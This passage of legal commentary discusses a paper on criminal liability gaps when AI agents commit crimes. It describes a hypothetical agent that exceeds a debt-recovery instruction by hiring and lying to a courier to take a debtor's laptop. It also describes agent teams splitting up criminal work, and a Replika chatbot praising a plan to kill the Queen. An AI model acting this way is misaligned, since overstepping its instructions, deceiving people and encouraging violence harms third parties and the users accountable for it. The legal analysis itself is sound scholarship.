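Criminal law punishes rather than compensates, and most serious crimes require a guilty mind as well as a harmful act. The fraudster in the invoice case had a guilty mind, but *The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers crimes in which perhaps nobody does. An agent with a payment card can hire people through sites such as Fiverr and Upwork, and a newer site, RentAHuman, lets agents advertise physical jobs directly. One agent advertised for someone to bring its user a Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona.

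Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to recover a debt. The agent hires a courier to collect a laptop from the debtor's office and falsely tells him that it belongs to the manager's firm. The courier believes this, so he isn't a thief. The manager neither asked for the laptop nor expected the agent to take it. The law could convict a human who had planned this and treat the courier as an innocent instrument, but it can't convict the agent, because software isn't a legal person and has no guilty mind.

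The paper describes three types of case. In the first, as with the laptop, the agent goes beyond a lawful instruction. In the second, the user is anonymous and nobody knows what they intended. In the third, a user deliberately orders a crime, and a team of agents divides the work among people who know only their own part. A true gap is possible only in the first case. The anonymous user is a chewing-gum problem, and the user who ordered the crime is clearly culpable, even if that is hard to prove.

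Agents can also encourage people who already intend to commit a crime. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot on the Replika app that he planned to kill the Queen, and it called the plan "very wise". He later broke into royal grounds with a crossbow. A person who had deliberately encouraged him in this way could have been guilty as an accessory. The chatbot couldn't be, so the case had no accomplice, though Chail himself was culpable.

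For the remaining gap, the paper proposes holding users and hired workers responsible on the basis of intent, recklessness or strict liability. Strict liability would apply to them when the risk is common knowledge. Knowingly getting around an AI system's safeguards would be a separate offence. Developers would be strictly liable for harms to the public.

Recklessness is the most attractive of these options. If the manager knew that her agent might take people's property and let it carry on anyway, she deserves some blame, much as the driver with epilepsy does. Convicting the courier under a strict liability offence would be much harder to justify, because he was deceived and may have had no way to find out.

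If the manager wasn't reckless either, the debtor may recover the laptop or its value but still want someone to be punished. In 2016, Danaher called this unmet desire for punishment a retribution gap. Civil liability can't close this gap, because a person can be ordered to pay without deserving punishment. A strict criminal offence would give the debtor only someone who didn't deserve to be punished. It would be better to leave the gap open, pay the debtor for the laptop and make the firm explain how its agent came to take it.
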